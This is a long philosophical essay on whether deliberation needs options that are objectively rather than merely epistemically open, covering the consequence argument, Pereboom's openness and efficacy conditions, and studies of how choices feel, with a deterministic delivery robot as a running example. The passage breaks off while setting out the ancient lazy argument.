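# Subjective and objective possibility in deliberation: open options, free will and machine choice

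## What does it mean for an option to be open?

Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, adopts the philosopher Derk Pereboom's definition of deliberation as an active mental process that aims to figure out what to do from among alternatives that exclude each other. A person choosing between the bus and the walk home treats both as things she could do. She will do only one of them, and if the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, they have already fixed which. So there seem to be two kinds of possibility, one that belongs to the world and one that belongs to the person who has not yet decided. How they relate is an old question in the debate about free will. It also comes up in computing, where programs that run on fixed rules routinely search among options.

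A delivery robot that has to carry a parcel across a building illustrates the difference. It can go by corridor A, which takes 4 minutes, or by corridor B, which takes 6. Its code is deterministic, so the same stored data and sensor readings always give the same output. The program estimates the time for each corridor, compares the estimates and sends the faster route to the motors, so the robot will take A. An engineer with a copy of the code and the map could work that out before the program finishes comparing them. But until the comparison ends, both corridors are on the program's list of candidates, and nothing in the robot's memory marks B as the one it will reject.

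Someone who calls corridor B "possible" at that moment could mean any of these:

- B is objectively possible. The complete state of the world and the laws of nature leave room for the robot to take B, whatever anyone knows.
- B is epistemically possible for the robot. Nothing the robot knows or treats as settled rules B out.
- B depends on the robot's decision. If the comparison came out in favour of B, the robot would go that way.

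The claim of objective possibility is false here, at least if the hardware works and nothing from outside disturbs it. The other two claims are true. (What the robot "knows" is loose shorthand for what its stored data and finished calculations settle.) An option is open to an agent, or subjectively possible, when it is epistemically possible for that agent and the agent takes it to depend on its own decision. The robot "takes" its route to depend on its decision only in the thin sense that its program uses the result of the comparison to set the route.

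The word "takes" matters more with people, because people can be wrong about what depends on them. A clerk who does not know that the last train has gone may deliberate about whether to catch it. Catching it is open to her in the defined sense, even though she cannot do it, because openness depends on what she takes to be up to her.

In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, the physicist Rovelli (2024) uses a very similar case, a laptop that plays chess. The laptop lacks the memory to store every possible game, so it explores various moves, evaluates the positions they lead to and picks one. Rovelli thinks the question of whether its move is already determined before it finishes calculating is badly posed. The move is already determined in the sense that the calculation can have only one outcome. In another sense the calculation determines the move, because without it there would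 be no move. He sees no conflict between the two, because dependence is transitive. The move can depend both on the calculation and on the earlier state of the world, since the calculation depends on that earlier state.

This answers the common worry that comparing options is pointless if the outcome is fixed. The eighteenth-century philosopher Holbach compared a human being to a swimmer whom the current carries along whether he consents or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) reports that philosophers on both sides of the free will debate now mostly regard that picture as a mistake. The current would carry the swimmer to the same place whatever he decided, whereas the robot's comparison is part of how it gets to corridor A. Without the comparison, the robot would stay where it is. Rovelli goes further and concludes that the future really is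 open from the perspective of the deliberating agent. That seems right if "open" has the meaning defined above, but a critic could accept this whole account of the laptop and still say that it never had a choice.

### Four cases

Some of the three claims can be true when others are false, and the combination varies from case to case. The table compares four cases: the robot's choice, an eclipse that astronomers have predicted, the decay of a radioactive atom, and a person deciding whether to resign when neither the past nor the laws of nature settle what she will do.

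| Outcome | Objectively possible? | Epistemically possible for the agent? | Dependent on the agent's decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot takes corridor B | No | Yes, until the comparison ends | Yes |
| The predicted eclipse does not happen | No | No, for someone who trusts the prediction | No |
| The atom decays within the next minute | Yes, if the law of decay is probabilistic | Yes | No |
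| The undecided person resigns | Yes | Yes | Yes, though some philosophers doubt it |

A person who has never heard of the prediction doesn't know that the eclipse is coming, so it is epistemically possible for her that it won't happen. But this gives her nothing to decide. The atom is a stronger example, because if the law is probabilistic, the most anyone could work out in advance is the objective chance of decay. The decay is then both objectively and epistemically possible, but it still isn't an option for the person watching the Geiger counter. She can decide to bet on it or wait for it, but not whether it happens.

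Suppose an engineer replaces the robot's comparison with a detector that sends the robot down corridor B if the atom decays within a minute and down A if it does not. This change makes B objectively possible. But B is no longer an option for the robot, because the estimates of 4 and 6 minutes no longer affect the route and the robot can't select B by comparing them.

The linguist Kaufmann (2026), in *Perspectives on possibility modals*, finds the same pattern in how people use the word "can". In one of her examples, a known puzzle, flood water threatens ten miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right one, everybody lives; if they block the wrong one, everybody drowns; if they block neither, one miner dies. "We can block shaft A" is true, and so is "we can block shaft B". But "we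 can block the shaft they are in" sounds false, even though one of those two actions would do that. The rescuers might happen to block the right shaft, but they have no way of making sure that they do.

The miners case also shows that an outcome can depend on the agent's decision without being an option. Whether the right shaft gets blocked depends on what the rescuers decide, since a different decision would give a different result. But they cannot get the right shaft blocked simply by deciding on "the right shaft". To be an option, something must depend on a decision for that very thing, so that it would normally happen if the agent decided on it. Corridor B passes this test, but the decay of the atom does not.

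The undecided person is harder to classify. She doesn't know what she will do, she believes it depends on her, and both outcomes really are possible. But critics have long argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that if her choice has no sufficient cause, she seems to have no more control over whether it occurs than over the spin of a roulette wheel in her brain. The philosopher Robert Kane replies that her reasons can cause her choice without making it certain, and a choice she makes for reasons does not look like a roulette spin.

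the work dull, she may think, and I have savings, so I will go. That reply helps with control. It does not make her the ultimate source of the choice, since her reasons have causes of their own. Either way, resigning is open to her in the defined sense. The atom gives some ground for doubting that objective possibility by itself adds anything to her control, though those who think free will needs it can answer that they never claimed it was enough.

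### Determinism and the positions on free will

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix a single future. In the usual precise version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a complete description of the world at any one time and a complete statement of the laws together entail a complete description of the world at any other time. Determinism doesn't imply that anyone could know the laws or use them to predict anything. It also differs from the claim that there are already truths about what people will do, because a statement about tomorrow can be true today without anything making it necessary.

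Determinism is also different from having deterministic code. The robot's program gives the same output for the same input, and it could do so even in a world whose basic laws are probabilistic. Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether quantum physics implies that ours is such a world. In a probabilistic world, there might be a minute objective chance that a stray particle flips a bit in the robot's memory and sends the robot down corridor B. Strictly speaking, B would then be objectively possible, but nobody would say that this gave the robot a choice.

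Philosophers disagree about what free will is, but many would accept a description that Peter van Inwagen gave in 1983. A person has free will if she is often in a position where she must do one thing or another, say speak or stay silent, and is able to do each. Others put the weight on whether she is the ultimate source of what she does. The main positions are these:

- Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. A compatibilist need not believe that determinism is true.
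- Incompatibilism denies this: if determinism is true, nobody has free will.
- Libertarianism, which has nothing to do with the political view of that name, is the incompatibilist position that people do have free will, and hence that determinism is false.
- Free will scepticism is the view that people lack free will. Hard determinists hold it because they accept both incompatibilism and determinism. Other sceptics think that creatures like us could not have free will whether determinism is true or false.

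Some recent writers use "compatibilism" for a claim about moral responsibility instead. The two claims are connected, but a person can consistently accept one and reject the other.

### The consequence argument

The best-known argument for incompatibilism starts from a simple thought. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past. We have no say over either, so we have no say over what follows from them. Van Inwagen gave the argument a formal shape, known as the consequence argument. Let H be a true description of the whole world at some time before there were any agents, let L be all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth at all, for instance that Jones keeps his hand on the desk. "□p" means that p is logically necessary. "Np" means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. The arrow "→" is the plain "if … then" of logic.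 There are two rules of inference:

- Alpha: from □p, infer Np. Nobody has a choice about a logical necessity.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq. If nobody has a choice about p, or about the fact that q holds if p does, then nobody has a choice about q.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. □((H and L) → P). This is what determinism amounts to.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This restates step 1.
3. N(H → (L → P)), from step 2 by Alpha.
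4. NH. Nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → P), from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. Nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP, from steps 5 and 6 by Beta. Nobody has a choice about P.

Since P could be any truth, nobody has a choice about anything. The argument depends mostly on Beta, which van Inwagen supported with examples. If no one has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and no one has a choice about whether life on earth ends if it does, then surely no one has a choice about whether life on earth ends.

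In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is nonetheless invalid. Together with Alpha, it lets us infer N(p and q) from Np and Nq, but that inference is invalid. One counterexample is a fair coin that nobody tosses, though somebody could have. Nobody had a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody could have made sure that it landed heads. The same is true of tails. But somebody did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, since she could have tossed it.

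Van Inwagen accepted the point and changed the operator. In the new version, we have no choice about p only if no one can do anything such that, if she did it, p *might* be false. Tossing the coin is such an act, so the counterexample no longer works. But the change also makes the premises about the past and the laws stronger, and so easier to deny. *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* proposes a repair that strengthens only one of the two premises. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield instead keep the old operator and combine the past and the laws into a single conjunction. They argue that nobody has a choice about this conjunction and that it logically entails P, so nobody has a choice about P.

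So the coin example did not refute the argument. Compatibilists mostly object to it on other grounds, often using an account of ability on which a person can do what she would do if she tried. If the argument worked, it would show that nobody, including the engineers who wrote the robot's code, has a choice about whether the robot takes corridor A. It would not show that the robot already knows the result of its comparison, or that the result makes no difference to the route. Corridor B would still be open to the robot in the defined sense. An incompatibilist can accept this and still hold that free will requires more.

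### How "can" shifts while the facts stay put

Part of the difficulty comes from the word "can". Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, proposed that such words are relative. To say that something can happen is to say that it is compatible with a certain body of facts or rules. Speakers usually leave it to the context to supply which, but they can often spell it out with a phrase that begins "in view of". Kaufmann gives examples with "cannot": Mary cannot be at the office, in view of what we know; she cannot work from home tomorrow, in view of company rules; she cannot sing this song, in view of her own make-up.

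Whether the robot can take B depends on which facts we consider, even if nothing about the robot changes. It can take B in view of its wheels and the width of the corridor, or in view of what it has calculated so far, but not in view of its complete state, its code and the laws of nature. If the building's managers keep robots out of B at night, it cannot take B at night in view of their rules, even though its wheels would carry it there. Two people who disagree about whether the robot "could have" taken B may have different facts in mind.

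Kratzer applied the idea to free will. She recalled a philosopher who claimed that a judge makes no sense in asking whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, because the murderer could not have done so given the whole situation of the crime. She thought the philosopher had misunderstood the judge, who was probably asking whether the murderer could have acted otherwise given only certain aspects of the situation.

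Compatibilists and incompatibilists seem to disagree about more than the meaning of "can". Weir (2016), in *Relative Modality and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, examines Alex Grzankowski's attempt to use Kratzer's account to support incompatibilism. If "can" means "can in view of the actual past and the actual laws" throughout the consequence argument, the argument is valid. Weir replies that a compatibilist will reject that choice of facts and might instead consider the situations most like the actual one in which the agent wants to act differently. On that reading, the argument fails. Weir concludes that Kratzer's account gives neither side much help. This seems correct, because both sides can accept that a claim about what someone can do depends on a body of facts and still disagree about which facts matter for free will.

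Van Inwagen denies that the dispute is merely verbal. He says both sides use "able" in the sense ordinary speakers have in mind when they deliberate and believe they can pursue each of their options. But this assumes that the "can" of deliberation is about what the world allows. Pereboom, whom Caruso quotes on this point, thinks it may often be epistemic, meaning that an option is open as far as the person knows, or may fall somewhere between the two senses. If he is right, a person who thinks "I could take the bus or I could walk" need not be saying anything that determinism would make false.

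## Must a deliberator believe that its options are objectively open?

Many philosophers think that when this person decides between taking the bus and walking, she assumes that both options are objectively open, which would be false if determinism were true. On this view, if she also believes in determinism, she contradicts herself every time she makes up her mind.

A common source for this idea is Kant, who wrote in 1785 that a rational being's will can be its own only "under the idea of freedom". Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, notes that some readers take this to mean that people must think of their own practical reasoning as undetermined. He leaves open whether Kant meant that, but finds the view in several later philosophers, who argue for it in different ways.

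Richard Taylor argued that a person who deliberates takes the choice to be up to her, and that she could not do so if she thought earlier conditions outside her control would produce it. Nicholas Denyer argued that people deliberate only about what might or might not happen, and that determinism makes the future necessary. Carl Ginet argued in 1966 that a deliberator must believe her choice will be effective. He thought determinism makes all choices ineffective, so a determinist either cannot choose at all or knows that she is constantly deluded.

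Ginet's argument seems the weakest of these. Kapitan points out that "ineffective" might mean that the choice plays no essential part in what happens. Determinism doesn't imply that, as the delivery robot's comparison of its two corridors shows. If "ineffective" only means that something earlier determined the choice, Ginet still has to show that deliberators must believe their choices aren't determined in this way.

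In van Inwagen's weaker version, someone who deliberates about whether to do A or B shows by her behaviour that she believes she can do A and believes she can do B. This claim doesn't mention determinism, but van Inwagen also holds, because of the consequence argument, that nobody in a deterministic world can do anything except what they actually do. He concludes that anyone who rejects free will faces "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency".

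### Where the inconsistency would be

It is harder to convict the determinist than it looks. She believes that the past has already fixed whatever she is going to do. But she need not believe of walking, or of taking the bus, that the past has fixed that. So there is no direct clash between her determinism and her attitude to either option. Kapitan thinks the argument has to go like this:

1. While she deliberates, she believes of each option that nothing has yet settled whether she will take it.
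2. She also believes that she will take one of them.
3. So she believes that she will do something that nothing has yet settled.
4. As a determinist, she believes that something has already settled whatever she will do.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, and Kapitan accepts that a minimally rational person who held all these beliefs would be inconsistent. He objects to step 1.

He suspects that step 1 is appealing partly because people confuse lacking a belief with believing the opposite. Someone who is still choosing between the bus and the walk normally has no belief that she will walk, and so no belief that anything has already settled that she will. But according to step 1, she believes that nothing has settled it. The phrase "she doesn't believe it" can describe either state. Someone with no view about whether the number of stars is even doesn't believe that it is even, but she doesn't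 believe that it is odd either.

Kapitan's own account starts from a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. A companion asks whether he is aware of anything that will cause him to take one branch or the other. He says no, and that as far as he can tell, it is entirely up to him. Kapitan takes "as far as he can tell" literally. The hiker presumes that no set of his own beliefs settles which way he will go. The hiker can consistently also believe that something he knows nothing about has settled it.

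Whether a deliberator treats an option as open depends on what it believes rather than what it knows. In Kapitan's example, a man believes that he will not fly to Copenhagen tomorrow. He doesn't know this, since an emergency might call him there, but he doesn't deliberate about flying because his belief already closes the option for him.

On the full account, to presume that an option is open, a person must presume both that she would take it if and only if she chose to and that none of her beliefs settle whether she will. Kapitan uses the example of Nadia, who is in an ice cream shop, to show that the first condition is not enough on its own. Nadia knows that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. But chocolate gives her a rash, and she is convinced that her fear of the rash will stop her from choosing it, so she doesn't treat chocolate as open.

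That leaves 32 flavours. Suppose an astrologer has convinced Nadia that it is already determined that she will not choose a certain one of them, but she doesn't know which. If step 1 is right, she can no longer rationally deliberate about the 32 flavours, because she no longer believes of each one that it is still unsettled whether she will choose it. Kapitan finds this unreasonable, because Nadia is hungry, has likes and dislikes, will get whatever she chooses, and is more likely to choose well if she thinks about it. He says his verdict is the same if Nadia is a full determinist who believes that all the flavours but one are closed.

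The astrologer case is convincing. The move from one closed flavour to 31 is easier to challenge, and Kapitan admits that intuitions clash here. But Nadia's reasons for thinking about ice cream do not depend on how many flavours are closed, as long as she cannot tell which ones are closed and would get whichever flavour she chose.

Daniel Dennett defended a similar view in 1984, and Dana Nelkin later developed another. Chevarie-Cossette (2020) reports in *Sceptical Deliberations* that Nelkin thinks rational deliberators are committed to the view that their deliberation can make a difference. Nelkin suggests that this may best be understood as a claim about what they would do if they chose differently. She also thinks they are committed to a kind of freedom that involves accountability, which would be awkward for free will sceptics even if determinism itself were harmless.

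### Pereboom's openness condition

Pereboom built on Kapitan's and Nelkin's proposals, as Caruso (2014) explains in a summary of Pereboom's book *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. Pereboom defends deliberation-compatibilism, the view that one can rationally deliberate while believing that one's actions are determined. His openness condition applies to each option that the person is considering:

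- She is not certain that she will take the option, and she is not certain that she will not.
- In addition, either (a) her taking the option is consistent with every proposition that is settled for her in the present context, or (b) if it is inconsistent with one of them, she does not believe that it is.

The condition excludes only certainty, which is stronger than belief. A man who has ordered fish on every previous visit to a restaurant may well believe that he will order it again, but he can still read the menu and deliberate. How confident he can be while deliberating is a further question.

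A proposition is settled for someone if she believes it and disregards any uncertainty she has about it, for instance when deliberating. Suppose a woman is planning an evening in another city. She treats it as settled that she will take the 6:10 train and that the journey lasts two hours. She knows trains get cancelled but leaves that out of her planning.

Now suppose she wonders whether to see a film there that starts at half past seven. She can't take the train and be on time, so seeing the film from the start is inconsistent with what is settled for her. But she hasn't worked this out yet. It seems wrong to call her irrational for weighing the film against dinner in the few seconds before she does, and (b) is meant to cover cases like hers. Once she sees the conflict, she has to drop the film or reconsider the train.

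Read literally, (a) is too permissive, because someone can satisfy it while wrongly believing that her option is inconsistent with what is settled for her. The intended requirement is presumably just that she must not believe that what is settled for her rules the option out. From here on, the openness condition is used in this sense.

The robot example shows more clearly why (b) is needed. Suppose the robot has estimated corridors A and B at 4 and 6 minutes, but hasn't yet run the instruction that compares the two numbers. Whatever its program uses as fixed is settled for the robot. That includes the two estimates and, on a generous reading, the rule that it takes the faster route. Together these imply that the robot will take corridor A, so corridor B fails (a) even though the program hasn't finished choosing. But it passes (b), because nothing in memory yet records that the estimates and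 the rule exclude it.

The same thing can happen whenever deliberation consists of working out what one's settled aims and information imply. If (a) were the whole condition, nobody could rationally deliberate in such a case, because the answer would already follow from what was settled. Adding a line to the robot's memory stating that its code is deterministic would also make no difference. The line does not mention either corridor, so the robot would still have to compare them.

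A human determinist is in much the same position. She believes that the past and the laws of nature rule out all her options but one. But the complete state of the past is not among the things settled for her, so she doesn't believe of any particular option that it is ruled out. (The openness condition is not enough by itself. Van Inwagen's example of a room with two doors, one of them locked, led Pereboom to add an efficacy condition, which concerns what the deliberator believes her judgement would bring about.)

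### Determinists who deliberate

Caruso offers a much shorter argument. One morning he rationally deliberated about what to wear, considering the weather and the people he might meet, while believing that causes beyond his control determined his actions. He concludes that one can deliberate rationally while holding that belief. He models the argument on G. E. Moore's proof of an external world, which relied on facts that Moore thought more certain than any philosophical argument against them.

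An opponent might say that Caruso only thinks he believes in determinism. Caruso replies that this assumes the point in dispute, and that believing that one believes something seems to be enough for believing it. He takes more seriously the objection that he deliberated that morning, but not *rationally*. Rational deliberation requires the relevant beliefs to be consistent, and his opponents say that his were not.

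This rejoinder seems right about Caruso's argument from his own case. Caruso can tell by introspection that he weighed up several shirts, but not whether everything he believed while doing so was consistent. Van Inwagen never denied that determinists deliberate, only that they can do so without contradicting themselves. So the case against van Inwagen has to rest on the openness condition. Caruso goes on to apply this condition to himself, saying he was not certain that he would pick the shirt he ended up wearing, nor certain that he would not. Still, as Kapitan says, when determinists who deliberate deny having any contrary belief, that is some evidence that they have none.

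Levy (2006), in *Determinist deliberations*, thinks that a determinist needs more than consistent beliefs. Consistency would be little comfort if believing in determinism put people under great psychological strain whenever they made a choice. He argues that other philosophers' cases did not rule out such strain, and offers one meant to show that a determinist can deliberate without inconsistency or strain. The demand for deliberation without strain is reasonable, but it is a somewhat separate issue from consistency. Strain would make determinism hard to live with, but would not show that deliberating determinists hold contradictory beliefs.

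In *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, Levy argues against a premise that the two sides share, that people can deliberate about an act only if they believe it is possible for them to perform it. Van Inwagen claimed that all philosophers who had thought about deliberation accepted this premise. If Levy is right, the dispute over whether "possible" is objective or epistemic starts from a belief that deliberators need not have.

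Chevarie-Cossette discusses Karen Nielsen's case of a climber whose hand is trapped under a boulder. The climber works out that he will die unless he cuts off the hand, but he doubts that he has the courage to do it. He would still be foolish not to consider it, so he can deliberate about it without believing that he can do it.

### Assumptions in place of beliefs

Chevarie-Cossette explains such cases by proposing that deliberation relies on practical assumptions as well as beliefs. In his main example, James is deciding whether to walk to work along Oxford Street or Divinity Street. James has no belief that either street is clear, but he assumes that both are for the purpose of deciding. This is reasonable because he has no reason to think otherwise. But he can't rationally decide to buy a yacht on the assumption that he will win the lottery.

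Beliefs still matter on this account because they limit what a person can reasonably assume. If James believes that Oxford Street is closed, he cannot assume that it is open. So a rational deliberator need not believe that she has alternatives, but she must not believe that she lacks them.

This clears many determinists of irrationality. A determinist who is also a compatibilist believes that she has alternatives, and she may have good reasons for believing compatibilism even if it is false. Chevarie-Cossette therefore thinks that the interesting question concerns people he calls leeway sceptics, who believe that they never have real alternatives. He argues that they cannot deliberate entirely rationally.

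Chevarie-Cossette's argument starts from the premise that deliberation aims at a decision. There is something wrong with deciding to do what you believe you cannot do. It is bizarre to say, "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot." He explains that decisions let people plan and coordinate, and nobody can plan around an act she thinks she cannot perform.

Now take Skye, a leeway sceptic who is choosing between a run and a swim. She believes that she cannot do one of them, but not which. Chevarie-Cossette accepts that someone with a hundred options can rationally choose among them if she believes that just one is closed. He denies that she can if she believes that just one is available, and he thinks that Skye's position is more like this. (Nadia, once she is a full determinist, would be in a similar position if she took determinism to mean that she had no real alternatives.)

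Once Skye decides to run, she can predict that she will, and infer from this that she can. Chevarie-Cossette replies that for at least a moment she will have decided to run without yet believing that she can. This gap may last much longer. If she decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects that she won't go, then as a sceptic she must also suspect that she can't. Someone who believes in alternatives can suspect that they won't go without doubting that they can.

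A sceptic might answer that a decision is rational as long as she would carry it out. Chevarie-Cossette replies that this answer takes "I can run" to mean roughly "I would run if I decided to", and that people often can do otherwise in that sense, which makes scepticism false. He considers it ad hoc to use one sense of "can" for deliberation and another for freedom and responsibility.

That last step is doubtful. Speakers constantly change which facts they have in mind when they say "can", and a sceptic may have good reason to do so here. She considers the whole past and the laws of nature when she denies that she has alternatives, but to plan her afternoon she needs to know whether the pool is open and whether she has a swimsuit. Chevarie-Cossette says that people make nearly all their decisions with an unspoken "God willing", and Skye could treat "if the past and the laws allow it" as another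 such proviso. Chevarie-Cossette concedes that his argument against the sceptic is probably less convincing than his account of deliberation, which seems fair.

### What people report

Kapitan thought that experimental psychology might have to settle the clash of intuitions about Nadia. Philosophers' reports of their own experience have not settled it. John Searle says that when we act, we sense that we could be doing something else with all other conditions the same. John Stuart Mill said that when we imagine having acted otherwise, we always imagine that something was different before the act, such as a stronger desire or new knowledge.

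In 2004, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues asked 96 undergraduates who had never studied the philosophy of free will to imagine or recall a tough decision after which they thought "I could have chosen otherwise". The students then picked the statement that best described what they had in mind. About two-thirds chose an answer like Mill's, that they could have chosen otherwise only if something had been different, such as their desires or the considerations that came to mind. About a third chose an answer like Searle's, that they could have chosen otherwise even if everything had been exactly the same. A few chose neither.

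Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, criticised this design. The original researchers had told the students to think "I could have chosen otherwise", so it is unclear whether the remembered decision came with any such feeling. The question also concerned the past, and what people say about tough decisions may not show whether they felt able to choose otherwise. Luther supposedly said "I can do no other" when he refused to renounce his writings, but he may have been expressing his commitment while still feeling that the choice was up to him.

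In their own three studies, they recruited people online and used the same procedure each time. Participants faced a simple choice and rated, from 1 to 7, whether it felt as if they could take either option. Those who answered 5 or more then learned about determinism under the neutral name "causal completeness", with examples and test questions. Anyone who answered a question wrong was corrected and got a second try. Those who passed rated a statement to the effect that, if causal completeness is true, their experience was mistaken or they couldn't really have chosen differently. A rating above 4 counted as incompatibilist.

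| What participants considered | Number who answered | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined sled ride: the feeling that they can go left or right | 27 | 4.93 |
| Imagined sled ride many years ago: the claim that they could have gone the other way | 45 | 5.24 |
| Imagined gift to one of two tree charities | 35 | 5.60 |
| Real gift to one of two tree charities | 37 | 5.78 |
| Real gift to a tree charity or a children's cancer charity | 40 | 5.85 |
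| Real choice between two buttons, one of which pays 5 cents | 41 | 5.34 |
| The same buttons: the feeling of not knowing which one pays | 38 | 2.66 |

All the means differ significantly from the midpoint of 4. The last row shows that participants mostly rejected the claim that, if causal completeness is true, they knew all along which button paid. Deery and colleagues conclude that people experience an ability to do otherwise, judge it incompatible with determinism, and don't confuse it with ignorance.

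The training had told participants that, under causal completeness, Obama's choice of Biden as his running mate "had to happen". Someone who then agrees that she couldn't really have chosen differently may just be repeating the lesson. Deery and colleagues reply that the sled study got the same result with a different wording, in which participants were asked whether something was mistaken in how the decision felt. But they had dropped that wording because participants might think they were being asked whether they had really had the feeling. The two wordings have different flaws, so getting the same result with both is some reason to trust it, although the means were lowest in the sled study.

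Honma and colleagues raise further problems in *Do we have (in)compatibilist phenomenology of deliberation?* (2026). Participants judged their experience only after a lesson on determinism, which may have influenced their memory of it. They could also have passed the true-or-false test without understanding much. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues found in 2023 that many people who had passed a basic comprehension test still misunderstood determinism. About 95% of one group agreed with at least one statement implying that beliefs and desires have no effect in a deterministic world. Another group did about as badly with statements that confused determinism with fatalism, and about two-thirds of a third group brought indeterministic assumptions into the story.

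As Honma and colleagues point out, the button study also did not test the epistemic account of openness. Participants reported whether they knew which button would pay, but the account concerns whether they knew which button they would *choose*. A person can be told that H pays without having decided to press it, or decide to press it without knowing whether it pays. So the low score in the last row of the table is not evidence against Kapitan or Pereboom.

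Even if better studies confirmed the main result, that most people experience their options as objectively open, this would not show that they believe it. A stick half under water looks bent to people who know that it is straight, and a determinist could likewise feel that both options are objectively open while believing that they aren't. The result also would not show that deliberation requires the feeling. Of the 50 people who completed the study with the cancer charity, seven did not report feeling that they could choose either option, though they faced a real choice.

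Such results would count against philosophers who, like Mill, say that nobody has this experience. They would also challenge Kapitan's claim that the feeling of freedom is only a sense of being free as far as one can tell. But van Inwagen's charge concerns what a deliberator must believe. To test that, researchers would need to find people who understand and accept determinism, and see whether they deliberate differently from everyone else. In the same study, the researchers could look for the strain that worried Levy.

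## Why is not knowing the outcome too little for deliberation?

In a case published in 1983, van Inwagen describes a man in a room with two doors. The man believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. Van Inwagen asks readers to imagine him deliberating about which door to leave by, which is hard to do. The man could think about which door to try first, or which handle to jiggle. But suppose the left door leads to a garden and the right door to a street. It makes little sense for him to compare the two, decide he would prefer the garden, and conclude that he will leave by the left door.

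Yet he meets the openness condition for both doors. For each door, he isn't certain whether he will leave by it, and he doesn't believe that anything he treats as settled rules out his doing so. Chevarie-Cossette notes that almost everyone who has written about such cases, on both sides of the dispute over determinism, thinks that deliberating would be irrational here. Nielsen, who described the trapped climber, is an exception.

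The case is awkward for determinists. In a passage that Caruso quotes, Pereboom explains that someone who accepts determinism and its consequences will believe, whenever she deliberates, that only one of her options is open. She usually won't know which one. The man is in the same position, so if he can't rationally deliberate about the doors, it seems she can never rationally deliberate about anything. To avoid this conclusion, a determinist has to identify a problem with the man's position that hers doesn't share.

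### The efficacy condition

Hilary Bok's 1998 answer, as Cohen explains in *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation* (2018), is that the man's deliberation makes no difference to which door opens. Cohen applies the same explanation to Richard Taylor's example of a soldier who knows that his superiors post a daily order about carrying arms and enforce it. Today's order is already up, but the soldier hasn't read it. He doesn't know whether he will be carrying a rifle this afternoon, but deliberating about it is pointless because his superiors will enforce the order whatever he concludes.

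Pereboom turned this idea into a second requirement, the efficacy condition. To deliberate rationally about whether to do A or B, a person must believe two things:

- If her deliberation led her to judge that A was best, then under normal conditions she would do A on the basis of that deliberation.
- If her deliberation led her to judge that B was best, then under normal conditions she would do B on the basis of that deliberation.

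The words "on the basis of" exclude cases where deliberation affects the outcome, but not through its conclusion. Chevarie-Cossette imagines an eccentric dean who hasn't offered him a job but will if he deliberates about whether to accept it. Deliberating would get him the offer whatever he concluded, because the dean rewards the activity itself.

The phrase "under normal conditions" allows for weakness of will. In one of Cohen's examples, a millionaire is deciding how much of her income to give to charity and thinks she may give less than she ought to. She can still deliberate rationally, although she isn't sure she will act on her conclusion.

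Kapitan requires a deliberator to presume that she would do the act if and only if she chose to. Because this condition concerns choice instead of judgement, it suits someone who has to pick between two equally good options and so never judges either of them best. Chevarie-Cossette suggests changing Pereboom's condition in the same way. But Kapitan's condition does not cover the step from judging to choosing, where weakness of will occurs.

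Nelkin requires the deliberator to believe that her deliberation is the "explanatory nexus" among her alternatives, which means that it would explain why she did one thing rather than another. A diner's deliberation has this role if it explains why she ordered an appetizer rather than a salad. If the man in the room got out because he decided to try both handles, his deliberation would explain why he left at all, but the lock would explain why he left by the left door rather than the right.

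### A blocked corridor and a fixed choice

Suppose the delivery robot is in the man's position. The building's control system reports that a fire door has shut one of the two corridors, but not which one. Given the robot's data, either corridor could be blocked. The program can still compare its estimates of 4 and 6 minutes and select A, but whether the robot gets the parcel through A depends on the fire door. The robot's data imply that it would not get through one of the corridors even if the comparison favoured that corridor, so the efficacy condition fails. The robot can still work out which corridor to try first.

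Now suppose that both corridors are clear, and the message says instead that the robot's code is deterministic, so there is one corridor it is certain not to take. The robot has again been told that one of its options is closed, but not which one. This time, though, it would get through whichever corridor the comparison favoured. An engineer could check this by changing the estimate for B from 6 minutes to 3, and the robot would go down B and arrive. If the fire door had shut B, the same change would send the robot to a closed door.

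Unlike the fire door, determinism doesn't prevent a decision from having its usual result. The only reason the robot won't take corridor B is that its comparison will come out against B.

The same is true of a person who believes in determinism and is choosing between the bus and the walk home. She believes there is one of these she won't do. But she can believe that she would walk if she judged walking best, and that she would take the bus if she judged the bus best. Determinism gives her no reason to doubt either claim. An incompatibilist may object that if the past has fixed her judgement, she cannot judge any other way. But the efficacy condition concerns what would follow from each judgement, and doesn't require her to believe she is able to make both.

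Pereboom's wording makes the condition too strict. Suppose the control system reports only that the fire door in corridor B is sometimes shut. The robot then has no basis for treating it as true that it would get through B, so it fails the condition. But it would be absurd to conclude that the robot can't sensibly compare the two routes, since nearly any route might turn out to be blocked. Chevarie-Cossette's James is in a similar situation, because he doesn't believe that either of his streets is clear.

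For this reason, Chevarie-Cossette prefers a negative condition, that the deliberator must not believe that there is an option she would fail to take even if she decided to take it. A robot passes this test if it knows that B might be blocked, but fails if it knows that one of the corridors is blocked. Kapitan gets a similar result by allowing the link between choice and action to be probabilistic. Either change seems an improvement, and neither weakens the answer to the two-door case.

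### The lazy argument

The efficacy condition also helps with a much older worry, known as the lazy argument. In its ancient form it concerns someone who is ill:

1. If it is fated that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

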